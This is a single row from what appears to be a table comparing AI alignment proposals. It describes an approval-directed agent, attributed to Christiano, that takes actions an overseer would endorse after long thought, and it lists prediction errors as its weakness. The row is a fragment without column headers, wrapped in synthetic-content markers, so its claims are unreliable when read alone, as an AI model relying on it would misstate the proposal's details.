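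| Approval-directed agent | Actions the overseer would endorse after long thought, perhaps with AI help | Errors in predicting what she would endorse | Almost none once the agent can predict her | Christiano |
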